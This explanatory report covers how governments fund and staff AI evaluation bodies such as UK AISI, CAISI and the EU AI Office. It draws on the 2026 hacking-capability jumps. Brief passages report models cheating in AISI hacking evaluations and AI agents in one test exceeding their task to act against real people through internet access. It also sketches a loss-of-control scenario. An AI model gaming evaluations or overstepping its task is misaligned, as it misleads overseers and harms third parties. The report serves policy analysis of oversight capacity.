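# Funding and staffing AI evaluation and monitoring bodies before a crisis

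## What do AI evaluation and monitoring bodies do, and what does funding them in advance mean?

An AI evaluation body is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Safeguards are the measures that keep a model from helping with harmful requests. Companies and non-profit groups do some of this testing, and since 2023 several governments have set up public bodies to do it too. These bodies concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

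Britain's AI evaluation body is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it in November 2023, and it was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The American equivalent is part of the Commerce Department and has had three names: the US AI Safety Institute from 2023, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from June 2025, and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have similar institutes, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a 2026 New York Times report published in The Star.

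These bodies are small by government standards. UK AISI reports funding of £66 million a year, and CAISI gets about $10 million. Funding such a body in advance means paying for its staff, computers, secure facilities and agreements with developers before an emergency shows they are needed.

### How a government tests a model

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published results for GPT-6.2 Astra, a general-purpose model from the American company OpenAI. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test of whether the model could break into a simulated, well-protected company network without human help.

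Such work starts with an agreement, which mostly takes time and trust to reach. UK AISI has no legal power to compel companies to provide models and relies on their goodwill, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). Voluntary agreements with the main developers give it models before release, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. But in September 2026 Anthropic, another American developer, let nobody outside the United States test its new model Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The American centre also works by agreement. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it had to renegotiate older ones to fit the government's new instructions, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding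 Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

What a tester can learn also depends on the access the developer gives. Testing only the public version reveals more about its safeguards than about the underlying model. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, lists what else testers need: a version without the training that makes it refuse requests, a way to switch off other safeguards, the means to train the model further on particular tasks, and regular talks with the company's own testers. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards against hacking switched off. A model in that state is a commercial secret and might be usable as a weapon, so the tester must keep it on secure systems. UK AISI divides its staff into groups that see only what their work requires,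 and gives code names to each company and each pre-release test. CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified settings.

Staff choose tests by working backwards from a way the model could contribute to harm. If they are worried about a beginner making a poison, the prompts should sound like a beginner's. The cheapest method is a large set of questions and tasks that a computer marks. Expert red-teaming and uplift studies cost more. In red-teaming, specialists try by hand to get dangerous help out of a model. Uplift studies measure how much better people do at a task with the model than with ordinary tools such as internet search. In 2024 UK AISI was piloting a system of tiers in which a worrying result at one level triggers the next. The automated tier takes one to two weeks, including checks and a report. Manual testing adds another one to two weeks, and a full assessment with experts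 and perhaps an uplift study can take several more.

To test hacking, UK AISI had built a cyber range called Zero Energy, a simulated network on which to practise attacks. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that the work took five months and that the institute predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. The security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence, helped to review its design. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberate way in. UK AISI's practice is to design a test, and even draft the report of its results, before a model arrives, because the time between access and release can be short.

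A model may have abilities that it does not show at the first attempt. Evaluators try to draw these out, a process they call elicitation, by rewording the instructions, training the model further, or adding software that lets it use tools and work for hours. A success proves only that the model can do at least that much, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) notes, and a failure may just mean that the testers stopped too early. When UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it capped each attempt on its ranges at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and the model was still improving when it reached the cap, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

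GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 attempts, while an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Twelve runs at that price come to about $2,000, which is very little compared with five months of specialists' work on the range. This suggests that people who can build this kind of test are scarcer than the money to run it, though that may not be true of other tests.

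Evaluators must then read the transcripts, which record everything the model wrote and did. IFP (the Institute for Progress, an American think tank) describes evaluators combing through hundreds of pages to see whether a model solved a problem by brute force, or failed because the question was faulty. Such checks matter because models can cheat. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating by models in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, and it has since released software to help people follow what a model did. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error in Zero Energy put the models further inside the network than the researchers intended, though without login credentials. The result is therefore good evidence about what the model can do once inside a network, but weaker evidence about whether it could get in from outside.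 UK AISI intends to test both starting points in the next version.

The published report lists other limits: the network was small, it had automatic protection but no security team monitoring it, and one of Windows' defences was off. UK AISI shares some of its results only with certain government agencies and companies. According to The Star, when the institute's red team finds a flaw in a model's safeguards, it tells the developer, which tries to fix the flaw and reports back.

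Other bodies then take over. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the NCSC addressed the public. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, urged organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours and to take offline any old system they cannot patch or monitor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Haigh also cautioned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

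### Evaluation, monitoring, regulation and emergency response

UK AISI's work on GPT-6.2 Astra was evaluation, which means testing one model at one time. Monitoring is the continuous tracking of AI development, use and incidents. UK AISI does both. In 2026 it published an analysis of 177,000 tools used by AI agents (AI systems that carry out actions by themselves) to learn what tasks people give agents. It also tracks how quickly the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete is growing. A body that only evaluated models would know little about those it didn't receive, or about how people use models after release.

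Regulation means binding rules that somebody enforces. In American car safety, one agency both tests and regulates. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards, a comparison that ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) draws. In AI, different bodies mostly do the two jobs. UK AISI stated in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not seek to mandate requirements for developers. But the EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, is a regulator and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

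Emergency response means containing harm that has begun or is about to begin. Bodies such as the NCSC or, in the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency respond to cyberattacks, and health authorities respond to disease outbreaks. An evaluation body can tell them what a model can do, but it does not patch hospital computers or trace infections. The arrangements for incidents caused by an AI system itself are newer. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reported that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October 2026 that the government would develop procedures for incidents involving AI agents, including ways to contain them and to support the people they affect.

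### What counts as a crisis

A capability crisis occurs when a new or newly discovered AI ability creates a threat that calls for government action within days or weeks. The most familiar kind is a jump in hacking ability. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete UK AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Less than eight months later, two models had beaten a far better protected one. If attackers get such an ability before the owners of real networks fix their vulnerabilities, the government has very little time to respond.

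An AI model that has already been released could lead to a crisis by helping people make biological weapons. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) imagine a company that tests a model, adds safeguards, and then publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that anyone can run it. Within a few months, somebody finds a cheap way around the safeguards. People with modest training can then get real help towards making a biological weapon, and nobody can recall the weights.

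Loss of control, the third kind, is the most disputed. Wasil and colleagues describe a scenario in which a company hands much of its AI research to an AI system, progress speeds up until the staff no longer understand the experiments, and eventually no one can stop the system. They concede that this particular scenario is quite unlikely on its own. A much milder failure has already happened inside an evaluation body. In August 2026, UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had gone well beyond their task and used their internet access to take sustained action against real people.

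*AI Emergency Preparedness*, an early paper on the subject, defines the term in its title as the ability to detect and prepare for time-sensitive national security threats relating to AI. Wasil and colleagues examine how well the American government could detect, prevent and respond to the two scenarios above and a third, in which a foreign state steals a powerful model's weights. When discussing the gaps, they add a stage between detection and response called escalation, in which a warning reaches officials who can act on it. Funding for testing does not fix failures at this stage, where a junior official may hear of a dangerous model and not know whom to tell, or may tell a superior who does not see why it matters.

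They make ten recommendations. To learn of threats sooner, the government would interview developers' employees regularly, staff a hotline with people who understand AI, and place inspectors inside the companies. To act on what it learns, it would need an emergency preparedness unit, more expertise among officials, written plans with agreed triggers, drills, and a clear division of duties between agencies. The last two recommendations are to protect model weights better and to coordinate with other countries.

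Wasil and colleagues see a strength of this approach in that policymakers need not agree on how likely each threat is. This is true for deciding what to prepare but much less so for deciding how much to spend, since a government that thinks a threat is remote will reasonably spend less on it. The ten recommendations also don't include cost estimates. The scenarios are more useful as a guide to timing. In the loss-of-control scenario, the government has 48 hours to halt development, secure the weights, and bring together experts on AI and national security. It could hardly do this without already knowing whom to call and what powers it had.

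### Standing, surge and spare capacity

Fire services have long faced this problem. A station's standing capacity is what it has before a fire starts, including the crew on shift, the engines, the map of hydrants and the agreement with the next town. Surge capacity is what the chief can bring in after a fire starts, such as off-duty firefighters and the next town's engines. Spare capacity is the part of standing capacity that routine work doesn't use. A station whose only engine is out at a car fire has standing capacity but no spare capacity until the engine returns.

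An evaluation body's standing capacity consists of its staff, computing power, access agreements, secure facilities and procedures. Its surge capacity would be experts on loan from universities, companies or other agencies, if they can arrive fast enough. Spare capacity is the hardest to recognize in a budget because it can look like waste in quiet times. Preparedness is the ability to detect, understand and respond to an emergency, as judged before one happens. It depends on all three kinds of capacity and on the agencies that must act on a warning.

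UK AISI's own incident gives some idea of how long one part takes to fix. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests while several of its teams, with help from the NCSC, worked on tighter internet controls and live monitoring of tests. Most testing could resume only in the week of 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The pause lasted at least four weeks, even though AISI already had the staff, computers and agreements. Zero Energy took five months. A capability crisis, by definition, leaves days or weeks. A government can probably buy more computing time at short notice, and perhaps borrow some experts. For everything else it could fund now or later, the question is what has to exist beforehand because it would take too long to build in a crisis.

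## How large are these bodies, and who pays for them?

Taxpayers fund UK AISI, the American centre and the EU AI Office. Britain spends several times as much on its institute as the United States spends on its centre, although most frontier models come from American companies. Other comparisons are harder because some figures cover one year and others several, and some staff totals include everyone in an office while others include only the people who test models or enforce rules.

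### The American centre

Congress funds programmes in two steps. An authorisation is a law that sets up a programme and says how much Congress may spend on it. An appropriation then provides the money for a fiscal year, which runs from October to September. For fiscal 2026, Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI, out of $55 million for AI research at NIST, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B 'Minibus' Funding Deal*. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported in July 2026 that the centre had also received $10 million in each of fiscal 2024 and 2025. Its appropriation stayed the same for three years, even though the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave it much new work.

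Some accounts give the centre's budget as $15 million, which includes a loan. The Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for technology projects at civilian agencies, lent it $10 million across fiscal 2025 and 2026, and IFP counts about half of that in each year. From February 2024 the fund required agencies to repay at least half of any new investment, and since May 2025 it has given priority to full repayment, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*. CAISI's terms may differ, but if it has to repay $5 million or more out of appropriations of $10 million a year, $15 million overstates what it can spend over the long run.

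Staff numbers are less certain than funding. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that UK AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff. IFP estimates that each technical employee at CAISI costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 29 people and $15 million for about 43, leaving nothing for computing or contractors. CAISI has also lost staff, according to ABC News. Its careers page (NIST, 2026), last updated on 30 September, lists no openings on the Frontier Assessment team, which works on methods for measuring what models can do, or the Partnerships team, which manages agreements with developers.

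For fiscal 2027 the White House requested $28 million for the centre, up from $11 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two of the agency's directors. IFP puts the request at $27 million, from the same base. The centre would use the money to test commercial models for dangers in hacking, chemistry and biology, to study China's leading models, and to assess how fast AI is progressing. In the same request, the White House proposed cutting funding for NIST's laboratories as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

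The House of Representatives offered the centre about half as much. In its report on the spending bill, the House Appropriations Committee (2026) provided up to $15 million, which must also cover a new grant programme for security features in AI chips. The House bill gives NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, almost exactly what the White House requested, so the difference reflects the committee's priorities within NIST rather than a lack of money. With the loan at an end, $15 million would leave the centre with about the same total as in fiscal 2026, and it would have to fund the grant programme as well. For comparison, the same report gives NIST up to $8 million to help train and certify first responders in using drones.

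The Senate's position is less clear. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill would give NIST $1.1 billion, but the committee's summary of it, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, does not mention the centre. Senators have been more willing to fund other AI programmes. According to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, their draft for the Energy Department includes about $468 million for the Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up science with AI.

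Authorising bills propose larger sums. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored H.R. 9363, which would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called the sum insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed.

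The withdrawal is weak evidence of opposition. Transformer reported that a House rule stops such bills from exceeding the appropriations committee's ceiling, which was then $20 million. The science committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, said he favoured a higher level, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the amendment. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, told the committee in July that the centre could use more resources. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, also asked for more money for it, according to ABC News. A broader draft bill by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would also authorise $100 million. They had not introduced it by July, and its clause overriding state AI laws had put off most Democrats. Even if one of these bills passed, Congress would have to appropriate the money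 separately.

By 5 December 2026 it had not done so. Congress had passed no regular appropriations bill when fiscal 2027 began on 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). A stopgap law funds the government until 11 December, largely at the previous year's levels, which for CAISSI means about $10 million a year. If the centre spent its loan on schedule, it now has about a third less to spend per year than in the summer.

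The administration could give the centre more money without waiting for Congress. IFP estimates that about 70% of NIST's main research account is flexible, so the agency's leaders could move some of it to the centre. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-off expenses, and other agencies could buy evaluations from the centre or lend it staff. IFP considers the purchases and staff loans piecemeal measures that could not support even a minimal version of the centre.

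### The British institute

Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article from September 2026, reports that UK AISI got £240 million from the British government in 2025. That is 3.6 times its annual £66 million, so the £240 million probably covers several years, with the £66 million being roughly one year's share of it.

On 24 October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute, as part of a package on AI risks ahead of its annual budget. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives no period for the money. If the institute received it all in one year, its budget would nearly triple, to £186 million. Spread over four years, it would add £30 million a year, raising the institute's annual budget by about 45% to £96 million. The longer period seems more likely, since the 2025 money also appears to cover several years and an institute of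 this size would struggle to triple its spending at once.

The package also included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats. This money does not pay for testing AI models and should not be counted as part of the institute's budget.

UK AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy, operations and strategy teams. IFP estimates that UK AISI and METR, an American non-profit that tests models, have six to ten technical people for each support worker. At that ratio, 100 technical staff would need 10 to 17 support workers, for a total of at least 110 people.

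UK AISI's budget leaves out one of its main advantages, which is priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing through Britain's AI Research Resource and the country's programme to build much larger supercomputers. The institute shares these machines with other researchers and does not have to buy them. A country that copied its £66 million budget without such machines would have a weaker body. The institute can also mobilise more than £15 million in grants for outside research, so people who are not on its staff do some of the work it supports.

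### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office looks larger than either by headcount, but most of its staff work outside its AI safety unit. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety* in June 2026. Just over 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, especially in cybersecurity.

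Two units enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The AI safety unit examines risks from the most advanced models, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and the other handles regulation and compliance. In August 2026 they had 71 people between them, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. If the safety unit was still the same size, about 30 of them worked on compliance. So about half of the Office's staff enforce the rules, and fewer than a third work on the dangers UK AISI tests for.

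The Commission expects to add about 40 posts to the two units during 2027, bringing the total to about 111. The Office's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026, so the new staff will arrive between five and seventeen months later. In the meantime, the Office can draw on the EU's cybersecurity agency and on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which first met in the summer. The panel's experts have other jobs and can give the Office only some of their time, so they are closer to surge capacity than to permanent staff.

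The 71 people also have broader duties than the staff of an evaluation body. They supervise ordinary obligations, such as the copyright policy that every provider of a general-purpose model must have, and the Office has opened channels for complaints from citizens, businesses and whistleblowers. Comparing all 71 with UK AISI's technical staff would overstate the EU's evaluation capacity. The closest equivalent is the technical part of the safety unit, which is less than half the size.

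The table sets out the latest figures. The dollar figure for Britain assumes an exchange rate of about $1.33 to the pound.

| Body and date | Money per year | Total staff | Technical staff | Who pays | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, 2026 | £66 million (about $88 million), before the extra £120 million | At least 110 (estimate) | More than 100 | British government | AISI; The Straits Times |
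| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million, plus about $5 million in loans | A few dozen (estimate) | Most of the total (estimate) | Congress; Technology Modernization Fund | IFP; Transformer |
| CAISSI, since October 2026 | About $10 million under the stopgap law | A few dozen (estimate) | Most of the total (estimate) | Congress | ABC News; The Vanguard USA |
| EU AI Office, June 2026 | Part of the Commission's budget | More than 140 | Most of the 40 or so in the safety unit, and perhaps others | European Union | Pisonero Hernández |
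| The Office's two enforcement units, August 2026 | Part of the Commission's budget | 71, with about 40 more posts in 2027 | Included in the row above | European Union | Politis |

### Why the published ratios disagree

ABC News reported in November 2026 that the American centre's budget was about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Four months earlier, Transformer had reported that UK AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding. The loan explains most of the difference between these ratios. Britain's $88 million is 8.8 times the $10 million appropriation, but only 5.9 times the $15 million that includes the loan. The lower ratio better describes what the two bodies could spend in fiscal 2026, but the higher one is closer now that the loan period is over.

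Both ratios will soon be out of date. If Britain spreads its extra £120 million over four years, UK AISI will have about $128 million a year, nearly 13 times CAISI's current annual funding. If Congress also granted the White House's full request for CAISI, UK AISI's budget would be less than five times as large.

UK AISI had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, which gave it up to twice as much money per employee. Some of the extra money may go on grants and equipment. Comparing the two bodies by budget alone would exaggerate the difference in staff, who take longer to acquire than money.

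A third comparison adjusts for the size of the two governments. IFP calculated that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share of its total government budget that Britain spends on its institute. This looks too high. The institute's £66 million is about 0.005% of Britain's annual public spending of about £1.3 trillion, and the same share of roughly $7 trillion in federal spending would be about $350 million. Even the lower figure is 35 times the centre's appropriation. But budget share is a poor guide to need, since the cost of testing a model doesn't rise with the size of the country that tests it.

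### Other countries and other sources of money

Ten other countries have set up organisations like UK AISI, often with British help, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Governments outside the United States and Britain also have AI laws, guidance and strategies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers these in twenty places without a frontier model developer, including the EU, and lists which rules existed and which were missing as of 30 July 2026.

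Four in five public bodies with a role in governing general-purpose AI had mandates older than the technology, so most of the work falls to regulators that already supervised certain companies for other reasons. Their budgets also cover that older work and may not show how many people work on AI. A country with little dedicated AI spending may therefore have some relevant staff, and one with many responsible agencies may have hardly anyone who can test a model.

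The study also found that almost none of the evaluation bodies in its sample had the power to act on their findings. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required model developers to undergo evaluation. Schwab and colleagues conclude that these governments have mostly built the capacity to observe models and have placed few duties on the companies that make them. This conclusion is about legal texts and does not measure how well the bodies are staffed. Voluntary arrangements can also work well as long as developers cooperate.

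The same legal position limits who can pay. Some regulators in older industries recover their costs through fees or levies on the companies they oversee. Schwab and colleagues point out that the governments in their sample cannot license or tax the companies whose models they have to deal with, so their own taxpayers bear the cost.

The leading American developers are subject to American law, so Congress has more choice. The EPIC Act, a bill before Congress, would create a foundation through which companies and philanthropies could support NIST's work, including the centre's. IFP favours using the foundation to pay for fellowships and partnerships with industry, but expects the centre to still need appropriations for its core work.

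## What happened when AI abilities jumped in 2026?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company chose not to release it to the public. Anthropic wrote in the system card, the document describing the model and its tests, that a limited set of partners would use it for defence. More than 40 companies and organisations received it to find flaws in their own systems, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The following months tested how well the American and British governments could respond to such a jump. Much of the evidence on the American response comes from anonymous officials, and some of their accounts conflict.

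UK AISI published its results on Mythos Preview within six days. According to The Star, it was the only government body outside the United States to get the model for safety testing. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. The same attack would take a person about 20 hours. The network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

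OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos Preview. Yellow's *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* says that GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71.4% of the expert tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, and finished the 32-step attack in two of ten attempts. These differences are too small to rank the two models. A government that had arranged access only to Anthropic's model would have had to arrange access to OpenAI's within weeks.

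Governments had some warning. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that UK AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Both new models then substantially exceeded even the faster trend. It was therefore public knowledge before April that hacking ability was rising quickly, but not how large the jump would be. More evaluators might have produced a better forecast, but governments would still have had to decide which agencies should get such a model and what those agencies should do with it.

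### Who had the model

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of the largest American banks at the Treasury to warn them about the model. The chief executives of Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America and Wells Fargo attended, according to Fox News' *Bessent, Powell summon Wall Street CEOs for emergency meeting*. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reported that concern about the systems banks use to send money had helped draw Bessent into AI policy.

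The Treasury and the Federal Reserve gave the warning quickly, but neither had access to Anthropic's Mythos model. A week later the Treasury was still seeking access so it could look for vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *US Treasury seeks access to Anthropic’s Mythos model*. The Federal Reserve had no access for at least three months after the meeting, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), while other institutions started patching.

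The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect power plants, banks and federal networks, had no access either. By 21 April the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, was using Mythos Preview, and CAISI was reportedly testing it. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do, but the agency could not use it to look for weaknesses.

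One possible reason CISA did not have the model is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let its AI be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The dispute can't be the whole explanation, since the NSA is part of the Defense Department and used the model anyway. CISA had also lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025 and had not replaced its chief AI officer, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). Axios could not establish whether this turmoil had slowed CISA's efforts to get the model.

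It was also unclear who decided on access. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials negotiating it for civilian agencies, and the Treasury was negotiating too. On 10 June, agency technology chiefs still had no clear direction from the White House on how to get or use the model (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*). CISA got full access around that time, two months after the announcement, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

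CISA's next steps suggest that it had enough people to use Mythos and had mainly lacked access. The shrunken agency took less than four weeks to put the model to work. By 6 July one of its teams was scanning government code with it and had already found a large number of vulnerabilities, according to CNA's *US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code*. Nobody outside knows how serious they were or how much code the team had covered. An agreement made before April, covering every agency that defends networks, could have saved most of the two months.

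CISA's work with industry probably suffered more from the staff cuts. An industry source told Axios that companies no longer knew who at the agency to share threat information with. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, said CISA lacked the people to advise policymakers on how the threat was changing. In May the agency was planning to hire more than 300 people, even as the president's budget proposed cutting up to 766 posts. Some experts had doubted CISA's effectiveness before the cuts, so returning to its old size might not be enough.

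IFP, which campaigns for a larger CAISI, argues that the events of April showed the federal government was "largely unprepared". It says that the White House hastily set up a task force after the model's release and that the bank meeting was impromptu. A Treasury spokesman gave a different account, saying that the White House had been leading an "ongoing core interagency taskforce" that was carrying out the first phases of a plan, according to CBS News' *Fed Chair Jerome Powell, Treasury's Bessent and top bank CEOs met*.

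The spokesman did not say when the task force began, so the two accounts may describe the same group. But if a plan was already under way in April, agency technology chiefs should have known by June how to get the model. This supports IFP's judgement that the government was unprepared more than it supports IFP's case for a larger CAISI. CAISI already had the model. With more staff it could have briefed other agencies better, but it could not have given them access. The government needed a single official with the power to decide who got the model and in what order, which would have cost very little.

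### The American centre's year

CAISI changed directors twice in April. The first new director, Collin Burns, was a respected AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, and the White House removed him after four days. According to a Washington Post account in Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*, officials removed him once they realised he had worked at Anthropic. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced him. In May, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about CAISI's new testing agreements without explanation.

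On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. It directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of advanced models, and let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. CISA didn't get full access to Mythos Preview until about a week after the order.

The administration also told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June. The order covered more than details that could help attackers, such as how a model breaks into systems. There is a reasonable case for keeping those details secret, and UK AISI withholds some of its own work. In a letter to the White House on 26 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd supported the NSA's role and asked the administration to let CAISI publish as much as possible. Budd (2026) pointed out that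 CAISI's reports had exposed security weaknesses in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which helped American companies avoid them. Members of Congress raised the halt again in August, and in November ABC News reported that the centre had still not resumed publishing.

More staff or money would not have prevented the halt, since CAISI had the reports and its superiors stopped it from releasing them. A legal duty to publish might have made the reports harder to block, though Congress would have had to include exceptions for secret information.

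The centre had even less influence over the largest American intervention of the year. By June Anthropic had a newer model in two forms. Its system card describes Fable 5, for general use with extra safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, and Mythos 5, for a few trusted partners with those safeguards lifted. On 12 June the company disabled access in response to a government export-control directive, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026). The White House had demanded that no foreigners use Fable, which led to a worldwide shutdown. The shutdown lasted nearly three weeks, until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company had addressed the government's concerns, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

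CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown. Transformer reported that the results had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle between Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. The centre may have played a larger part in ending the block. Financial Express, citing Politico, reported that Fall was behind the talks with Anthropic's executives about restoring access.

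Neither account suggests that the centre had too few people to test the model in time. More testers could have given the same officials a more thorough report, but the officials could still have ignored it. It would probably have helped more to have a settled procedure that specified who received the results, who decided, and what kind of finding justified a block. It is harder to say whether such a procedure would have led to a better decision. The centre could not publish, so outsiders cannot check whether its results supported the shutdown.

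In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. It named the Commerce Department as a participant but not CAISI. On 20 July Fall resigned after three months, the third head of the centre to leave in about a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*.

The administration gave no reason. A department official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In April, however, the department had praised Fall for bringing the scientific leadership the country needed to lead the world in evaluating frontier models. If the official's account is right, the department knowingly left the centre with a temporary head through the spring and summer. Officials expected to name a successor within weeks,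 but more than three months later they had not, and the director of NIST was doing both jobs. Higher pay might attract more candidates, but it would not have kept Burns, whom the White House removed after he had taken the job.

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director. According to CNA's account of the report, a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the centre six months earlier. If so, officials at both Commerce and the White House were managing the centre during the publication halt and the June shutdown.

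Some critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and perhaps more money. The move might well get test results to decision-makers faster, after slow delivery caused problems in June. But ABC News described the new reporting line as informal, and in October Trump also assigned Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate AI policy. With several senior officials now involved, it is still unclear who would make the decisions in an emergency.

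### Did the British institute find more?

Transformer argued in July that UK AISI routinely finds vulnerabilities that other agencies miss. It cited the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which it said list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card does have sections on two UK AISI evaluations, one of alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) and one of monitorability (how well people can follow what the model is doing).

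The contrast does not hold for the whole year, though. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 has sections on both CAISI's and UK AISI's evaluations of the model's hacking ability. So in the spring, CAISI was doing the same kind of testing as UK AISI on the same model, with less than a third of the staff. Transformer's two examples date from around the time the administration stopped CAISI from publishing. A developer also chooses what goes into its card, and CAISI may report some findings privately or in classified form. So although the cards are good evidence of UK AISI's contribution, they are weak evidence that CAISI found nothing.

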